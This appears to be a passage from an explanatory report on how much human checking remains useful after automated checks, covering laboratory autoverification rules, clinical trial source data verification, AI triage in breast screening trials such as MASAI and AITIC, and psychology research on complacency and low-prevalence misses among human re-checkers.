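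Testing automatic rules takes a lot of human time before the rules save any. Testing 65 rules for hepatitis B on 3,000 reports took 275 hours, including 240 spent comparing the software's verdicts with the specialists'. Across 30 types of test, 51 of 833 rules did not work as intended. Most of these failures were human errors, such as a misplaced capital letter that stopped a warning from appearing.

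Rules can also stop working after they have passed their tests. The Mayo Clinic's central laboratory, which handles about 8,000 specimens a day, installed new analysers that used a different message to report burst red cells. The software still checked for the old message, so for three tests it released results that it should have held. Nobody noticed until a technician saw one of these results go through. Running more real samples through the whole system would have revealed the new message, but simulated results, which are cheaper and cover more cases, would not. The College of American Pathologists requires the laboratories it accredits to retest the rules after any change that could affect them.

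Maintenance can also reduce false alarms. A false alarm about burst cells means taking the patient's blood again. The Mayo Clinic laboratory worked out how much interference a liver test called AST could tolerate at different levels. With the new limits, it rejected 1.5% of samples instead of 8.1%, which avoided 708 repeat blood draws in about a year.

### Comparing trial data with patient records

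In a clinical trial, hospital staff copy facts from patients' records onto the trial's forms. Traditionally, monitors then visit the hospital and compare the forms with the records, a job called source data verification. It can account for up to 30% of a trial's cost, according to *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

The I-SPY COVID trial provided an unusual chance to see what data verification achieves. It tested drugs on 1,111 severely ill patients during the pandemic, when monitors could not visit. After every drug arm had closed, a government funder asked for verification anyway. Monitors checked 340,532 entries for 333 patients and changed 1,234 of them, or 0.36%. The changes did not alter the conclusion about any drug, but they moved the day of recovery for nine patients, usually by two days, and added two previously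 unrecorded medical events.

Checking the I-SPY data took 61,073 hours and $6.1 million, or nearly 50 hours per corrected entry. At about 183 hours per patient, it is an extreme case. The hours include travel, training and meetings, and the patients were in intensive care with a new form every day. In ICON6, a cancer trial that organisers verified for a marketing application, the visits took an average of 1.2 days per patient, according to *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*. *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)* (Lane, Davis and colleagues, 2013) reports a mean of 51 minutes in a prostate cancer trial.

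The 0.36% also may not apply elsewhere. The hospitals and monitors chose which patients to check, so they may have picked tidier records. None of the drugs came close to success, and a few wrong recovery dates are less likely to change a clear failure than a narrow result. The 0.36% also counts only the errors that monitors noticed. If they caught half, the real rate was 0.72%. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a literature review, found no study that had measured the absolute accuracy of this checking. It warns against cutting the checks without knowing how many serious errors they catch.

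### What only the patient record reveals

Software that checks data on entry can find a missing field, an impossible value or two entries that contradict each other. In I-SPY COVID, it also graded abnormal blood results. The error rate fell from 0.37% to 0.29% at hospitals where software began copying blood results and medicines straight from the patient's record, though some of that fall may reflect staff getting used to the forms.

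The monitors had hospitals fill in 11 extra forms for medical events, but nine of those events already appeared in the blood results or on a daily checklist. No automatic rule could have found the other two, a mild heart attack and a serious bleed in the gut, because nobody had entered any data that a rule could check.

Plausible wrong entries are just as hard to detect. One patient's form showed more oxygen support than the patient had received. Both levels were believable for someone so ill, so only a comparison with the hospital record could have shown which was right. The correction moved the patient's recovery date from day 11 to day 4.

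Central review did catch other mistakes without such visits. Of the 25 corrections during the verification period that affected the main outcome, 16 came from the trial's committees and hospital staff in their normal work, and nine from verification. But some organisers have wanted both central review and full verification. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* describes a British trial of 533 patients whose organisers already looked centrally for missing and unusual data. Near the end, they decided to verify everything as well, to strengthen their conclusions.

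### Full and reduced monitoring compared

The best evidence on checking less comes from the ADAMON study, reported in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017). The study randomly assigned 213 hospital sites in 11 academic trials to full or reduced monitoring. Under full monitoring, monitors compared all the data with the patients' records. Under reduced monitoring, the amount of checking depended on the trial's risk. In low-risk trials, monitors visited each site once and checked consent forms for every patient so far and other key data for at least a fifth of them. In medium-risk trials, they checked key data for at least a fifth of patients at sites without noticeable problems and half at sites with them.

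Independent auditors, who did not know how each site had been monitored, then looked for serious breaches of the trial's rules. They found at least one for 64.2% of patients under full monitoring and 59.2% under reduced monitoring. After adjustment for differences between trials and sites, the two rates were almost equal. Full monitoring could still be better, but by at most about 8 percentage points. Monitors spent 2.7 times as long on site under full monitoring.

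In ADAMON, reduced monitoring did as well as full monitoring partly because full monitoring achieved little. Many breaches could no longer be corrected by the time a monitor saw them. If nobody took a blood count before a round of chemotherapy, for example, a monitor who finds the gap months later can't fill it. But a reviewer can correct a wrong figure in a contract summary before anyone uses it. ADAMON therefore gives little support for cutting checks where errors are easy to repair.

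Its own data show that full monitoring can help when a hospital fails to report a serious medical event, because a monitor who finds the event in the patient's record can have it reported late. Auditors found 23 events still unreported under full monitoring and 50 under reduced monitoring, or about 3 and 6 per 100 audited patients, although these figures don't adjust for differences between the trials. The main result doesn't show this difference because auditors also counted late reports as breaches.

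ADAMON also shows that checking a sample can estimate errors without removing them. Monitors found problems for 62% of the patients they fully checked under full monitoring and 64% of those they fully checked under reduced monitoring. A sample was therefore enough to show what was going wrong, and an organiser could use it to retrain staff or simplify the trial's rules. But it could not reveal an unreported event in a patient outside the sample.

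It is less clear that risk ratings direct monitors to the sites with the most errors. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* looked back at 43 studies monitored under the ADAMON scheme and found fewer problems in those rated high-risk, possibly because such studies are regulated more closely from the start. High-risk studies may still need more checking, since each error could do more harm. ADAMON itself excluded high-risk trials. Brosteanu and colleagues describe another study, TEMPER, designed to test whether central checks can identify the sites with problems. Its monitors visit each site flagged by the central checks and a similar unflagged site, then compare what they find.

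### What made less checking possible

Both fields have fairly stable inputs. A laboratory runs the same tests on the same analysers for years, and a trial uses much the same forms throughout, so this month's error rate is a reasonable guide to next month's. The Mayo Clinic's trouble began when it changed its analysers without updating the rules. An organisation that replaces its language model faces a similar problem. The new model's outputs may look the same but contain different errors, so the old test results no longer apply.

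People in both fields also know most of the ways things go wrong. Laboratory staff have long dealt with burst cells, clots and mixed-up tubes, and they can write a rule for each. But knowing the type of error isn't always enough. Trial monitors know that hospitals forget to report medical events, but a missing event leaves no entry to test. A summary that leaves out an important clause creates the same problem.

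The most useful check is a second measurement that takes little extra work. In Bangkok, the laboratory first tried to catch partial clots with stricter limits and more of the analyser's own warnings, but clots still got through at about the same rate. It then had the blood-count analyser send an alert whenever it found a clot in the patient's other tube, which cut missed clots by 48%. In Shenyang, the laboratory already measured fibrinogen, the protein that clots are made from. After five partial clots got through in the first month of testing, it added a rule that compared fibrinogen with the clotting times. Staff found no missed errors among the 11,257 samples that passed the next month.

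For trial data, the second measurement to check against is the patient's record. This takes much less work when software can copy data directly from the record than when a person has to read it. In I-SPY COVID, software could copy only a small part of the data.

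## What happened when software took over readings in medical screening?

Studies of screening software need tens of thousands of women and years of follow-up, because a breast-screening programme often learns that it missed a tumour only when the woman develops symptoms, perhaps a year later. A laboratory that doubts a potassium result, by contrast, can test a fresh blood sample the same day.

### Cancers that two readers miss

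Under double reading in Norway, if either radiologist sees anything suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more images and possibly a biopsy. Hovda and colleagues found a median reading time of 25 seconds across more than 438,000 readings. Of every 1,000 examinations in 2024, 72 went to a consensus meeting, 32 led to a recall and about 6 led to a cancer diagnosis.

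According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme found only 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading. Most of the others were found as interval cancers, whose number is the closest measure screening has of the errors that get past its readers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

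The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of how many cancers readers miss. It includes some that grew so fast that the earlier mammogram showed nothing. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted only 20% to 30% of interval cancers. Researchers have to go back to the earlier mammograms to identify the misses. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists sort 429 interval cancers by whether the earlier images showed no visible cancer, minimal signs or a cancer that the readers should have caught. The count also leaves out slow tumours that readers miss in one round and find in the next.

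A randomised trial avoids part of this problem. Fast-growing tumours should be equally common in both groups, so a clear difference in interval cancers would suggest that the way the images were read caused it.

### MASAI: usually one reader instead of two

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with the software. In the software group, only images with the top score of 10 had a second reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that only 7.2% of images in this group received a 10, although the software's makers had set the scale to put about a tenth of images at each score.

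The radiologists made 61,248 readings in the software group and 109,692 in the other, a difference of 44.2%. The software group had slightly more consensus meetings, 2,023 compared with 1,958. The printed reading totals are almost exactly what we would get by counting each meeting as two readings, so the 44.2% probably already accounts for the extra meetings.

Screening found 338 cancers in the software group and 262 in the other group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The software group also had more recalls, 1,110 compared with 1,027, but nearly all the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, and only seven more women had a false alarm.

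*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 interval cancers in the software group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance, here 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The results are therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with the software to 18% more, and 18% is just inside the margin. A difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance, though ecancer presents the result as a 12% reduction.

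Sensitivity was 80.5% in the software group and 73.8% in the other, and specificity was 98.5% in both. About two-thirds of the rise in sensitivity comes from finding extra cancers that would not have surfaced within two years, rather than from missing fewer cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the software group had found its 338 cancers but also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

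Finding those cancers may still have helped the women. Many would probably have turned up at the next screening, when they were larger. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Hernström and colleagues found 53 more invasive cancers in the software group and 23 more that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Among cancers that had not spread, the software group had no more of the lowest-grade kind, which is the least likely to become dangerous. The next screening rounds should show how many of the extra cancers were just found earlier.

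In MASAI, the software sorted the images and also helped radiologists read them. Radiologists could see each image's score while they read it. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists switched the marks on after a first look without them. The scores and marks may have helped the first reader find enough extra cancers to offset any missed without a second reader, so the trial doesn't show that sorting alone can safely replace the second reader. A third group, with sorting but no marks or visible scores, would have separated the effect of sorting from the effect of the help.

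The radiologists also overruled the software often. It gave 1.2% of images an extra-high score. The radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled 38.9% of them. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial does not support replacing radiologists with AI, Gommers told ecancer.

The Capital Region of Denmark has used a similar arrangement routinely since November 2021. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* reports that the software sent about 70% of mammograms to a single reader. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple*, workload fell by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%. These figures compare women screened before and after the software was introduced, so other changes over those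 years may explain part of the difference.

### AITIC: most images cleared without a reader

The Spanish trial AITIC tested an AI strategy on 31,301 women. The software cleared the images it rated low-risk, and nobody read them. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast* (2026) reports that this reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% compared with standard double reading. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women.

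Recalls rose by 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%), and the trial did not show that this increase was within its accepted margin. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the two recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5% but wrongly says they met the target.

Clearing an image can prevent a recall or miss a cancer, but it cannot increase the number of recalls or of cancers found. All the extra recalls and extra cancers must therefore have come from the images that radiologists still read with the software's help. The gain of 1 cancer per 1,000 is what remained after subtracting any cancers the software had cleared, so some tumours may have been missed among the unread images even though the detection rate rose.

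The results also depended on the type of image. Among women who had tomosynthesis, which builds up a picture of the breast in thin layers, detection and recalls stayed about the same while the workload fell by 65.5%. With ordinary mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. The workload fell by a similar amount for both types, so leaving images unread doesn't inevitably increase recalls.

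AITIC had a paired design, in which every woman's images went through both strategies. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read even the images that the software cleared, so no woman depended on the software alone. Because both strategies covered the same women, chance differences between groups could not distort the comparison. Researchers could also identify each cancer that the software cleared and the standard readers caught.

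Researchers can learn much less from a paired design about the cancers that both strategies miss. If either strategy finds a tumour, doctors treat it, and it never becomes an interval cancer. The remaining interval cancers are the ones both strategies missed, so they count equally against both. Researchers can count how many were in the cleared group, but they can't compare the interval cancer rates that each strategy would have produced on its own. Radiologists may also read differently when they know another pair of readers will see the same images. Answering these questions would take a trial that randomly assigns some women to have their low-risk images cleared with no human back-up.

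Norwegian data suggest which tumours could be lost. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* describes a test of software that also scored from 1 to 10, using a set of old images deliberately rich in cancers. Of the 949 cancers that two radiologists had found at screening, 26 (2.7%) scored from 1 to 7, as did 109 (36%) of the 305 interval cancers. If the software had cleared every image with a score of 7 or less, the programme would have lost the 26 cancers found at screening, but not the 109 interval cancers, because the radiologists had already missed those.

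The software and the radiologists therefore tended to miss the same cancers, which makes it less harmful to let the software clear images but also makes the software less useful as a second check. A newer version may not help much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of* compares two versions of one commercial system. The share of cancers that got the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5% for cancers found at screening, but stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

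### Cancers that readers found in images tagged as normal

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a German study that offers another way to estimate how many cancers would be missed if software cleared images without a radiologist. The software tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal, but radiologists still read them. For each examination, a radiologist could choose an ordinary viewer or one that showed the software's results. If a radiologist using the second viewer was about to pass an image that the software rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. These alerts led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers.

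The AI group included 154,891 examinations with a normal tag. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 recalls. Without human reading, the programme would have missed those 20 cancers and spared 1,885 women a recall that found no cancer. If two radiologists each spent the study's average of 39 seconds on each examination, they worked about 170 hours for every cancer they found.

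PRAIM also modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged images. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard double reading, compared with 17.6% higher when people read everything. This is encouraging, but the estimate depends on the 20 cancers being a fair count of what people can find in such images.

The 20 cancers may be an undercount. The software also tagged images in the comparison group, without showing anyone the tag. Radiologists found 25 cancers in that group's 107,164 tagged examinations, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 when they could see the tag. At the higher rate, clearing the AI group's tagged images would have missed 36 cancers instead of 20. With so few cancers, part of the gap could be chance. Radiologists also chose which examinations to read with the software, so the two sets of images may have differed. They recalled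 slightly more of the women when they could see the tag, so the gap doesn't simply mean that they cleared these images without checking them properly.

PRAIM had no follow-up data on interval cancers when its results were published, so all these figures leave out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Three of its authors worked for Vara, which makes the software.

### The French estimate of 77% fewer second readings

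In France, a second radiologist reads only mammograms that the first one has judged normal or benign. Women with suspicious images go straight to further tests. The second radiologist is therefore looking for the few cancers the first one missed, and software might rule out many of the images.

Benoît Mesurolle and colleagues tested triage software on 55,589 old mammograms from 42,419 women. Murphy, in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, reports that the software rated 76.6% of the mammograms low-risk. The original screening records included 183 additional recalls, which led to 12 cancer diagnoses, only one of them in the low-risk group. Murphy credits these recalls to the software, but the second readers probably made them, because what appears to be the study's registration on MedPath describes old images from women whose first reading was normal or benign.

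On that basis, radiologists made about 42,600 second readings of low-risk images to find one cancer, and about 13,000 second readings of the other images to find 11. At a minute per reading, each cancer found took about 710 hours in the low-risk group and 20 hours in the other. Second readings of low-risk images are therefore among the best candidates for removal. But one case is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the true number for a group of this size could plausibly be five.

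RT Medical, a secondary source, reports interval cancer rates of 0.47 per 1,000 in the low-risk group and 2.16 per 1,000 in the rest. The low-risk rate would mean about 20 interval cancers in that group. The second reading caught one cancer there, so removing that reading would have raised the number of cancers that got past screening in the group from about 20 to 21.

The 77% reduction applies only to second readings. The first radiologist still reads every image, so total readings would fall by about 38%. The estimate assumes that first readers would be just as careful if they knew most of their negative verdicts would be final. Syfrah lists a French trial that could test this, in which no second radiologist reads the images that the software rates as negative or of low suspicion.

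### Readings, minutes and recalls

An average across these studies would mean little. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined the cancer detection rates from MASAI and two other prospective studies, but advised against using the result because the studies addressed different questions. The amount of reading saved also depends on where each programme sets its cut-off for "low-risk".

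The number of readings is also an unreliable measure of radiologists' time. Each year, Norwegian radiologists spend about 6.5 person-years reading mammograms and 6.2 seeing the women they recall. Hovda and colleagues assumed that a reading takes 1 minute and a recall takes 60. Applying those times to MASAI and AITIC gives the following result per 1,000 women, if AITIC's workload is treated as a count of readings.

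| | MASAI | AITIC |
|---|---|---|
| Readings saved | 920 | 1,272 |
| Reading time saved | 920 min | 1,272 min |
| Extra recalls | 1.5 | 7 |
| Extra recall time | 90 min | 420 min |
| Net time saved | 830 min | about 850 min |

AITIC saved over a third more readings than MASAI but hardly any more time, because its extra recalls used up a third of the saving.

Even this overstates AITIC's saving, because the images that software clears tend to be quick to read. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on images tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. Skipping the 56.7% of images tagged as normal would therefore have saved only about 43% of the reading time. At those speeds, AITIC's skipped readings would have taken about 830 minutes, but the extra recalls would have used up half of that, leaving a saving of about 400 minutes. MASAI would still have saved about 670 minutes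 after recalls, because it skipped the second reading for both easy and harder images.

These figures are rough because they apply German reading times and Norwegian recall times to Swedish and Spanish screening. Tomosynthesis takes longer to read than an ordinary mammogram, which would increase AITIC's saving. The ranking could also change if a programme let software clear low-risk images, as AITIC did, but gave radiologists less help with the other images, which produced the extra recalls. In PRAIM's model of unread images, recalls fell by 5.7 per 1,000 women. At an hour each, that would add about 340 minutes to the saving.

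Extra recalls add work, but that work may find more cancers. MASAI had 83 extra recalls and 76 extra cancers detected. AITIC's rates imply about 220 extra recalls and 31 extra cancers detected, or about seven extra recalls per extra cancer. A programme might accept either trade-off, but it should not describe AITIC's mainly as a way to save radiologists' time.

### Cervical smears: an earlier attempt

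Software also took over part of cervical screening, long before the current systems. A trained screener searches a slide of tens of thousands of cells under a microscope for a few abnormal ones. By the early 2000s, machines could scan the slide first and pick out the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. The screener looked at those areas and examined the whole slide only if something seemed wrong. One of the machines could also mark a slide as needing no further review.

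The British MAVARIC trial tested two such systems on 73,266 samples from women in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009. Screeners read a third of the samples in the usual way only. They read the rest both in the usual way and with the machine's help, so this part of the trial was paired, like AITIC. Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues reported in 2011 that machine-assisted reading found 8% fewer of the moderate or severe changes that can lead to cancer, while specificity rose by only 0.6%.

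Screeners got through 60% to 80% more slides with the machines, but the researchers did not recommend them for routine screening. They were uncertain whether the machines were worth the money, and the loss of sensitivity was a strong argument against using them.

Laboratories would have missed less than 1% of the serious changes if they had released the routine screening slides marked as needing no further review without anyone looking at them. Most of the loss in detection therefore came from slides that people checked only in the places the machine had chosen. Showing people only part of each slide saved time on nearly every slide, but it was riskier than releasing a smaller number of slides unseen.

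The British screening programmes then saved more work by testing for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers. By the end of 2019, England had switched to testing every sample for the virus first. A screener now looks at the cells only if the test finds HPV, so most samples are never examined under a microscope.

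## Do people check less carefully after a machine has checked?

In the British MAVARIC trial, screeners missed more abnormal cells when they looked mainly at the places a machine had chosen. Having people re-check everything should prevent this, but only if they look as carefully as they would without the machine. Psychologists have tested whether people do, using circuit boards, simulated mammograms and a simulated chemical plant.

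### Five missed defects

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for scratches, cracked capacitors and bad soldering in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred, and moving the mouse over them sharpened one small square at a time, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student looked at and for how long. About half the students worked alone. The others checked the boards after a robot arm had appeared to photograph them and mark the defects in red. They had to find any defects the robot had missed and remove any wrong marks.

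The researchers decided in advance which defects the robot would mark, so it did not inspect the pictures itself. It marked all 72 defects in the first three-quarters of the session (240 pictures) and 19 of the 24 in the last quarter, which made it 94.8% reliable overall.

Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed (a 34% miss rate), while students who worked alone, with no marks on any board, found 4.2 of the same five (15%). The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they searched or how much of each picture they uncovered. Both uncovered about 90% of the area, sped up from about 19 seconds per picture to 11 as they got used to the task, and said they had tried hard.

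This is the worst way for a re-check to fail, because the organisation pays for the full checking time but catches fewer errors. A reviewer who skims at least saves some hours, and a manager may notice the short reading times. Here, even a record of every mouse movement did not show which group was missing more. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest that the students looked at the defects without taking them in. They cite an earlier experiment in which people opened the information that would have exposed an automated assistant's error, but did not know what it contained. In another, most pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display but did not notice that the mode was wrong.

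If the lawyer in the contract example spent the full two minutes on each of the 865 unflagged figures, the work would take 29 hours and would normally catch 9 of the 10 remaining errors. If detection fell by as much as it did in the circuit-board experiment, the lawyer would spend the same 29 hours but catch only 7, missing 3 errors instead of 1.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Each student's score depends on only five defects, and the groups differed by less than one defect. The researchers report a p-value of .029, but the test statistic they give corresponds to about .07 on an ordinary two-sided test, which is weak evidence. Their tests of search time and area cover only the first three-quarters of the session, before the robot missed anything. The students also knew researchers were studying them. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Cymek says measuring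 the problem will take field tests with skilled workers.

The students' re-check added less than it could have, but the robot still helped a lot. If the students left its correct marks in place, robot and student together found about 98% of the defects, while students working alone found about 80%.

### When a colleague has already looked

One explanation is social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task when sharing it than when doing it alone. For example, people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too. The effect is stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, and when a partner is doing well.

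Cymek and Manzey tested this with human double checks in 2022. Participants did three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant, including checking product quality. Some worked second in line and saw the verdicts of a first checker who was almost always right. They checked less often as the session went on and missed more bad products than people who checked alone. Second checkers who could not see the first checker's verdicts did not cut back on their checking.

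Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, repeated the test with only one task. Participants searched simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden in visual noise. Second inspectors saw scripted marks that supposedly came from a partner. The marks were correct for three-quarters of the session and then stopped, which left nine targets unmarked.

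| | Seconds per image | Targets found, of the last 9 | False alarms per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second inspector, shown marks | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

The second inspectors spent significantly less time than the first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. Most of the gap between first and second inspectors seems to come from the first inspectors trying harder because they knew a partner would see their marks. The second inspectors found almost as many targets as people working alone, so this experiment did not reproduce the circuit-board result. They may not have had much room to do worse, since people working alone found only about a third of the targets. The sudden absence of marks may also have made the second inspectors more careful.

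Better evidence for loafing comes from an experiment that varied how people expected their results to be judged. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automatic system alongside other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who believed that only the pair's joint result would count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners found no more failures than one person did. Partners who expected individual feedback each monitored about as well as people working alone, and in their case a second person did help. The automation was equally reliable for every group, so its reliability can't explain the difference.

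It is less clear that people loaf when their partner is a machine. The students who followed the robot said they felt as responsible for the result as those who worked alone. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people filling gift bags with cotton balls worked no more slowly or carelessly with a robot than by themselves. A lawyer who is the only person re-checking a figure has nobody to share the blame with. Loafing is a more obvious risk when two lawyers re-check the same figures and nobody records who missed what.

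### Relying on a machine that is usually right

Automation complacency means monitoring a reliable machine less closely than its real error rate warrants, and it can affect someone who works alone. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the machine for their attention. Cymek also cites an experiment in which people caught fewer of a machine's errors when they had other work to do than when monitoring was their only task.

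On that account, the circuit-board result is not a typical case of complacency, because the students had only one task and kept looking at the boards. A lawyer who re-checks figures between phone calls is a more typical case, and could do worse than the students.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separate two ways relying on a machine can go wrong. They use "automation bias" for cases where a person follows the machine's wrong advice. They link complacency to cases where the machine fails to give a warning and the person doesn't notice the problem unaided. When a reviewer re-checks AI output, accepting a false alarm is a case of automation bias, and overlooking an unflagged error is a case of complacency. An organisation can measure the first from the flags its reviewers accept, but it has to audit unflagged items to find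 the second.

How much people rely on an earlier check seems to depend on how well they have seen the checker perform. In a document-checking experiment that Cymek describes, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader had been highly reliable, but not when the first reader had been less reliable. In another experiment, some inspectors of copper parts heard that the first inspector was highly experienced, but that inspector's marks covered only 66% of the flaws. These inspectors found as many flaws as those who had heard nothing about their partner. People may discount a checker's reputation when they can see its mistakes, but they will see few mistakes from a good pre-check.

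### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even a reviewer who works hard and doesn't trust the machine too much may miss a larger share of the remaining errors after a pre-check, because there are fewer to find. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured it in 2005. They found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

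Wolfe gives two reasons. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up sooner on images where they have found nothing. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large increase in the evidence people required, about 1.8 standard deviations, but no clear change in their ability to tell a target from something harmless. That estimate is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

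Experience does not seem to protect people. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) ran the most realistic test, reported in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in normal work than in that session, where half of the cases had cancer.

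The effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports a test in which even novices were no more likely to miss rare abnormalities, possibly because the abnormalities were easy to see. This offers little reassurance about re-checks, because the pre-check has often already caught the easy errors.

In the contract example, 5% of figures are wrong before the pre-check, compared with about 1.2% of those it passes and nearly 30% of those it flags. The lawyer should therefore find it easier to catch the 40 errors among the flagged figures and harder to catch the 10 among the rest. A better pre-check would make it harder still to stay alert for the errors it misses. If it caught 49 of the 50 errors, only 1 in 856 unflagged figures would be wrong, and a lawyer could read for 28 hours and encounter only one error.

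The rarity of defects could also explain the circuit-board result by itself. Students working alone had 96 defects to find, while those following the robot had only five, none of which appeared in the first 240 pictures. A third group, working alone on boards with only five defects, would have shown how much of the drop came from rarity and how much from the robot.

### Sensible economy or complacency?

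A reviewer who checks less after a good pre-check may be doing the right thing. In Lijo's model, the best checking time was much shorter for outputs that had passed the pre-check. The reviewer is complacent only if they check less than the remaining errors justify.

Wanting more evidence before raising the alarm can be sensible too. Suppose that following up a suspicion costs 10 minutes if the output turns out to be right, and saves 590 minutes if it is wrong. The reviewer should follow up when the odds of an error are better than 10 to 590. Those odds are the odds before looking, multiplied by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times likelier the reviewer would be to see this if the output were wrong than if it were right. The evidence therefore has to be stronger than

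(10/590) ÷ (odds of an error before looking).

Without a pre-check, 500 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong and 9,500 are right, so the required strength of evidence is 0.32. Among the outputs that passed the pre-check, 100 are wrong and 8,550 are right, so the required strength rises to 1.45, about 4.5 times as high. Even then, a sign of error only needs to be 1.45 times as likely in a wrong output as in a right one to be worth 10 minutes of the reviewer's time, so these figures would not justify ignoring real doubts.

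The simplest way to tell whether reviewers are being economical or complacent is to check whether they save time. An economical reviewer misses a few more errors but finishes sooner. The students who followed the robot missed more errors without saving time. They may have saved mental effort, which the researchers suggest measuring from brain activity. Even when people save effort, the organisation may not benefit. In Cymek and Manzey's chemical plant study, the second checkers did not put the effort they saved into the task that only they had.

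False alarms also help to distinguish caution from inattention. People who want more evidence before reporting an error will report fewer real errors and fewer false ones, while people who have stopped paying attention will miss more real errors but not necessarily raise fewer false alarms. Cymek's second inspectors raised far fewer false alarms than people working alone and found almost as many targets, which looks more like caution than inattention. The PRAIM results look less like caution, because radiologists who could see a normal tag found cancers less often but recalled women slightly more often.

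An organisation could also test whether its reviewers respond to the error rate by changing it. People in the document-checking experiment did respond, keeping up their effort when the first reader was less reliable. If reviewers don't slow down when a new language model makes twice as many errors, they probably weren't adjusting to the error rate before.

To decide whether its reviewers check too little, an organisation needs to know how many errors remain after the machine check, how many of them reviewers find in a given time, and how much harm a missed error does. It can estimate the remaining error rate by auditing a sample, and the detection rate by planting errors. It should also ask reviewers how many errors they expect. Reviewers who underestimate the error rate may only need the correct figure, but those who know it and still check too little may be too busy, or may have less reason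 than the organisation to care about errors.

### Planting errors

Airports in many countries plant false threats to keep screeners alert. Software adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and, as soon as the screener spots the image, shows a message that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take extra training.

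Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students looked for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, they saw 150 ordinary displays, a fifth of which contained a target, mixed with 50 in which the researchers had planted one. After each planted target, the screen showed where it was. The students found 75.6% of the real targets, compared with 68.0% when no targets were planted, and did not raise significantly more false alarms.

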